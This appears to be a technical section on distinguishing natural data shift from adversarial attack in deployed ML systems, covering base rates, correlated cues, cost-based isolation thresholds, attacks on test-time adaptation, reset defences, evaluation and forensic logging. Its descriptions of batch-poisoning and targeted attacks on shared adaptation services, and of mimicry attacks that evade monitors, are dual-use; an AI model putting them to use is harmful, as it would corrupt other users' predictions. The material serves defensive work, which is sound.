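Using a detector at the wrong base rate can be worse than having none. In *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics*, Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) analysed a theoretical classifier that was 93% accurate, the best possible for its data. They added a detector designed for conditions in which half of all inputs confused the classifier, and reversed the classifier's answer whenever the detector fired. In ordinary conditions, where only about 7% of inputs were confusing, this lowered accuracy to 79%.

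Echauz and colleagues conclude that a system should respond to sustained campaigns, which raise the error rate, rather than to single suspicious inputs. They also doubt that anyone can measure intent from an input's numerical values. That seems right for the input alone, but outside evidence such as network logs may help establish intent.

### Cues that fail together

Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the cues are independent within each cause. Suppose two cues each go off in 95% of attacks and 5% of natural shifts. If they were independent, both would go off in 90% of attacks and 0.25% of natural shifts, a combined ratio of 361. The probability of an attack would then be 27%.

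Now suppose that all the false alarms from both cues come from dense fog, which makes up 5% of natural shifts. Both cues then go off together in 5% of natural shifts, and their combined ratio is about 18, slightly less than the ratio for one cue alone. The probability of an attack is still under 2%. An operator who multiplied the two cues' ratios would overestimate that probability fifteenfold.

Cues often overlap. For example, blur lowers an image's sharpness, the classifier's confidence and the number of objects detected, so three alarms may all come from one dirty lens. Measuring how often each combination of cues occurs under each cause corrects for this overlap. If the data are too scarce for that, the monitor should group cues that share a likely cause of failure and count each group as one cue.

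### When isolating a channel pays

Suppose that a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a false attack alarm, and that the available response is to isolate the suspect channel. If *p* is the probability of an attack, isolating the channel has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and leaving it connected has an expected cost of 50*p*. Isolation pays when

50*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/51, which is about 2%.

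Satellite receivers that distinguish spoofing from reflections make the same kind of comparison. In the running example, the probability after the first cue is 1.87%, just below the threshold of 1.96%, so the system should keep the channel connected. After the second cue, the probability is 16%, well above the threshold, so the system should isolate the channel.

The next table gives the average loss over 1,000 abnormal windows, one of which is an attack. We assume that the second cue goes off in 90% of attacks and 9% of natural shifts, and we count a false attack alarm as a loss of 1.

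| Rule | False attack alarms | Attacks missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never isolate | 0 | 1 | 50 |
| Isolate after the first cue | 50 | 0.05 | 52.5 |
| Isolate only after both cues | 4.5 | 0.145 | 11.7 |

Acting on the first cue alone catches 95% of attacks but is slightly worse overall than ignoring the cue. Requiring both cues before acting misses more attacks, but the resulting loss is less than a quarter as large.

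After the first cue, the probability is too close to the threshold for the comparison to be reliable. If attacks made up 1 in 900 windows instead of 1 in 1,000, the probability would be 2.07% and the decision would change. The threshold is also correct only if isolation prevents all the damage. If it prevents only half, the threshold rises to 1 in 26, or 3.8%.

### Leaving the cause undetermined

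If a monitor's only labels are "natural" and "attack", its output will often be a guess. A third label, "undetermined", lets the operator gather more evidence before acting. Suppose an inspection adds a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and always settles the cause. It is worth doing when both immediate choices have an expected loss above 0.2, which is true for any probability of attack between 0.4% and 80%. Both 1.9% and 16% are in that range, so even after two cues the operator should inspect before isolating, provided that waiting is safe. If it isn't, the 1-in-51 threshold applies.

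In their simulated oilfield, Aljumaily and colleagues found that weighing costs this way was cheaper for operators than escalating every alarm, mainly because the system deferred ambiguous cases. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar case for computer networks. Acting on every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies that include a waiting time.

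A monitor also needs a way to report both causes at once, since Li and colleagues warn that faults and attacks can mask each other.

### Acting safely before attribution

A system can safely wait to identify the cause only if it has already limited the danger with steps that suit both natural shift and manipulation, such as slowing down, leaving more room or handing over to the driver. Knowing the cause matters most for steps that are hard to reverse, such as retraining on the data or blocking a customer.

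Widening the uncertainty of a suspect sensor is one such safe response. Suppose a camera measures an obstacle at 40 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and a radar measures it at 30 metres with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The usual method weights each reading by the inverse square of its standard deviation, which gives 38 metres. If the monitor raises the camera's standard deviation to 4 metres, the estimate drops to 32 metres. The car then brakes earlier, without the system having to determine why the camera is unreliable.

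The response still has to suit the failure. Ferreira and colleagues treat detection and reaction as separate design problems. They advise that when a model encounters a kind of object it wasn't trained on, the reaction shouldn't depend on a better prediction. A system can meet that requirement by slowing down, but not by running the same model again.

Safe responses have drawbacks. If a car in fog produces one abnormal window a minute, a 5% false alarm rate means three needless slowdowns an hour. Passengers may tolerate that, but drivers behind may not expect it, and a driver who is asked to take over too often learns to ignore the request. Ferreira and colleagues note that a car that stopped for every object it sensed would be too cautious to use.

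Attackers can also set off the response deliberately. Someone who can't make a car crash may still be able to make it stop by spraying mist on the lens. Repeated false alarms can also make a real attack easier, because guards who get used to them become lax. Axelsson traces this danger to security advice from 1948. In the distance example, an attacker who controls the radar could dirty the camera so that the system gives the false radar reading more weight.

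Graded responses limit this damage. The system might only increase its following distance after a first alarm, and require stronger evidence or immediate danger before making a full stop. It should also avoid relying entirely on one remaining sensor. Some damage will remain, because a system that never reacted to provoked alarms would also fail to react to real ones.

### How models adapt while running

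In *test-time adaptation*, a deployed model updates itself using the inputs it receives, without knowing the correct answers. Many methods begin with *batch normalisation*, a step inside the network that rescales each internal feature:

normalised value = (value − mean) / standard deviation.

An ordinary deployed model uses the mean and standard deviation from training. An adapting model recalculates them from the current batch of inputs, which can cancel out a change that affects every image, such as fog lowering the contrast. Some methods then adjust the model's parameters to make its predictions more confident.

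Adapting to a natural shift can greatly improve accuracy. In *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier on the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. Recalculating the normalisation raised its accuracy from 57% to 78%. If a monitor misclassified those corruptions as an attack and froze the model, the system would lose that gain until the error was corrected.

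Adaptation also makes each prediction depend on other people's inputs. Suppose a feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in ordinary images, so an image with a value of 12 gets a normalised value of 1. If an attacker supplies half the batch, with an average value of 14, the batch mean becomes 12 and the same image gets 0, even though the attacker never altered it.

If the model also updates its parameters, the harm can continue after the attack ends. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) describes how manipulated inputs can steer these updates and so worsen predictions on later, clean inputs.

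### Targeted attacks on adaptation

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* studied a shared service that processes several users' inputs in one batch. The attacker had a copy of the original model but couldn't see or change other users' inputs. The attacker aimed to make the service misclassify only inputs that carried a chosen marker, while keeping its other predictions close to normal.

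When the attacker supplied half the batch, the attack succeeded on about 90% of marked inputs in many of the tests. Success fell to about 60% on average when the attacker's share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when it was usually near 10%. The overall mix of predicted labels barely changed, so a monitor that tracked only that mix would probably miss the attack.

Existing defences had mixed results. Discarding uncertain inputs failed because the attacker's inputs produced more confident predictions than ordinary inputs did. When the batch mean was replaced with a median, the attack still succeeded 72–84% of the time on CIFAR-10-C. Averaging the model's parameters over time cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the attack raised it again to about 41%.

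The attack also worked better on more heavily corrupted images. Bad conditions are the main reason to turn adaptation on, so natural shift and attack are likely to occur together when adaptation is most useful. The study didn't test monitors that track drift over time or look for anomalies in internal features, and those might do better.

### Freezing, limiting and reversing updates

*Freezing* stops the updates while the cause is unknown. To prevent the batch effect as well, the model must return to its stored normalisation values. Freezing is a good first response if the original model is still safe to use, but it can lose a lot of accuracy during natural shift, as the CIFAR-10-C result shows.

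A few correct labels can help a system decide when to freeze adaptation. Zhang and colleagues tested a model on photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, with no attacker involved. When images of the same class arrived together, an adaptation method that had worked well in other orders fell to 22.58% accuracy, while the unadapted model reached 50.88%. Their controller, which checks some labels and then chooses between adapted and unadapted predictions for each batch, reached 51.28%.

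The labelled inputs have to be representative. Zhang and colleagues show that if the sample favours the wrong choice strongly enough, more labels only increase the controller's confidence in that choice. A rare marked input could easily be missing from the sample, so good average accuracy doesn't rule out a targeted attack.

*Limiting* reduces the influence of any one input or user. The service can cap each account's share of a batch, or process accounts it doesn't trust separately. The targeted attack works only if the attacker's and the victim's inputs are in the same batch, so separation would block it unless the attacker had a trusted account. Limiting also makes batches smaller, which usually makes adaptation less accurate.

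Koziak and Guo's method limits the influence of any single version of an image. It makes several altered copies, drops the version that agrees least with the others, and adapts using a weighted average of the rest. This made several adaptation methods more robust to attacks prepared in advance on another model. An attacker who designs inputs to survive the alterations would be a harder test.

*Reversing* restores an earlier model. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested this on long streams of slowly changing image corruptions, again without an attacker. The table gives accuracy for one type of network and one adaptation method:

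| Treatment | Easy stream | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| Continuous adaptation | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| Full reset at fixed intervals | 60.0% | 50.5% | 23.3% |
| Partial reset when predictions bunch together | 60.6% | 51.6% | 24.5% |

Continuous adaptation eventually performed worse than no adaptation, because the model learned from its own mistakes until it assigned nearly everything to a few classes. Both kinds of reset prevented this. In another experiment, a more sensitive trigger caused more unnecessary resets but still improved accuracy. Resetting therefore suits either cause, so the operator can do it before knowing which one applies.

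After a suspected attack, a full reset is safer than the partial reset used by Lim and colleagues. They reset mainly the layers nearest the output and pull important parameters back towards their earlier values, which preserves useful learning but could also preserve an attacker's changes. The restored copy must also predate the attack, so the service should keep the original model and several dated versions.

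An operator also needs to know when adaptation is failing. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates a model's error rate from its uncertainty and raises an alarm when even a cautious estimate exceeds the original error by a set margin. The monitor raised no alarms on unchanged data and detected severe noise within 25 steps, with the chance of any false alarm during a run limited to 20%. It also caught a model that had collapsed to predicting a single class.

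Like a drift alarm, this one doesn't identify the cause. A targeted attack that produces confident errors on a few marked inputs might not trigger it, since those errors would hardly raise average uncertainty. Schirmer and colleagues also caution that the delay may be too long where late detection would cause serious harm.

### Testing an attribution claim

A convincing test of attribution needs more than clean data and one attack:

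| Test cases | What to include | Main error to report |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Weather, sensor wear, faults and new populations | False attack alarms for each kind |
| Ordinary attacks | Several methods and strengths | Missed attacks for each method |
| Mimicry attacks | Imitations of each natural shift by an attacker who knows the monitor | Missed attacks, and the damage they still do |
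| Both at once | Attacks during each natural shift | Missed attacks and missed faults, counted separately |

The natural shifts and attacks used to test a monitor should be equally severe. One way to match them is to adjust each until it lowers the model's accuracy from, say, 90% to 70%, then repeat the test with cases matched on the size of the drift statistic. Otherwise a monitor can succeed by labelling every large change an attack, as a raised threshold did in the *USAD* comparison with CIFAR-10.1. Ferreira and colleagues add that the tests should cover every threat the safety analysis finds likely for the application.

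Some test conditions must be new to the monitor, so testers should hold out whole recordings, sites, kinds of weather and attack methods. This avoids the near-copies that inflated the power-grid scores. Testers should also set all thresholds before seeing the held-out cases.

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of what an operator needs. An evaluation should report the error rate for each kind of case, along with the share left undetermined and the time taken to decide. The undetermined share matters because a monitor that always returns "undetermined" would never mistake natural shift for manipulation, but it would be useless.

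The results should also reflect a realistic base rate of attacks. With the first cue from the running example, 95% of alarms are correct if half the test cases are attacks, but only 1.9% are correct if 1 in 1,000 is an attack. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are correct) together with recall (the share of attacks caught). It warns that precision is misleading when the test contains too many attacks, and recommends reporting false alarms relative to the amount of harmless activity, so that readers can judge how much work they would create.

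Showing with 95% confidence that the false attack alarm rate is below 0.1% requires about 3,000 independent natural windows with no false alarms. Frames from one foggy drive don't count as independent.

### Records that can settle the cause later

An undetermined case is useful only if someone can return to it, so the system should start saving evidence before anyone cleans, resets or replaces anything. The most useful records are:

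- **Raw sensor data** from before, during and after the alarm, with synchronised clocks.
- **Commands and messages** as sent and as received, with network and access logs.
- **The monitor's scores**, including those below the alarm threshold, and the secret schedule of any active test.
- **Weather, maintenance and calibration records**, with photographs of the equipment before repair.
- **Model versions and input batches** from before and after each update, if the model adapts.

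Early records can matter most for identifying the cause. Ahsan and colleagues analysed two cases in which the later events were the same, but one began with a system fault and the other with injected false data. A record near the start of the chain distinguished them. Both cases could be diagnosed without logs for five later points, but losing that early record might have prevented a diagnosis.

Continuous raw recording takes a lot of storage. A system can instead keep only the last few minutes, overwriting older data, and lock that recording when an alarm sounds. It should copy the locked data to a separate machine, since an attacker who controls the first could delete them. Identifying a slow attack requires a longer history, so the system should also keep daily summaries and occasional raw samples.

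If the model adapts at runtime, engineers can use its saved versions to rerun an update without the suspicious inputs. If the errors disappear, those inputs caused them, though an unusual but honest customer could have sent them. Account and network records then help engineers decide whether the sender was such a customer or an attacker. Each settled case also improves the operator's estimate of the base rate of attacks, which may have started as a rough guess.
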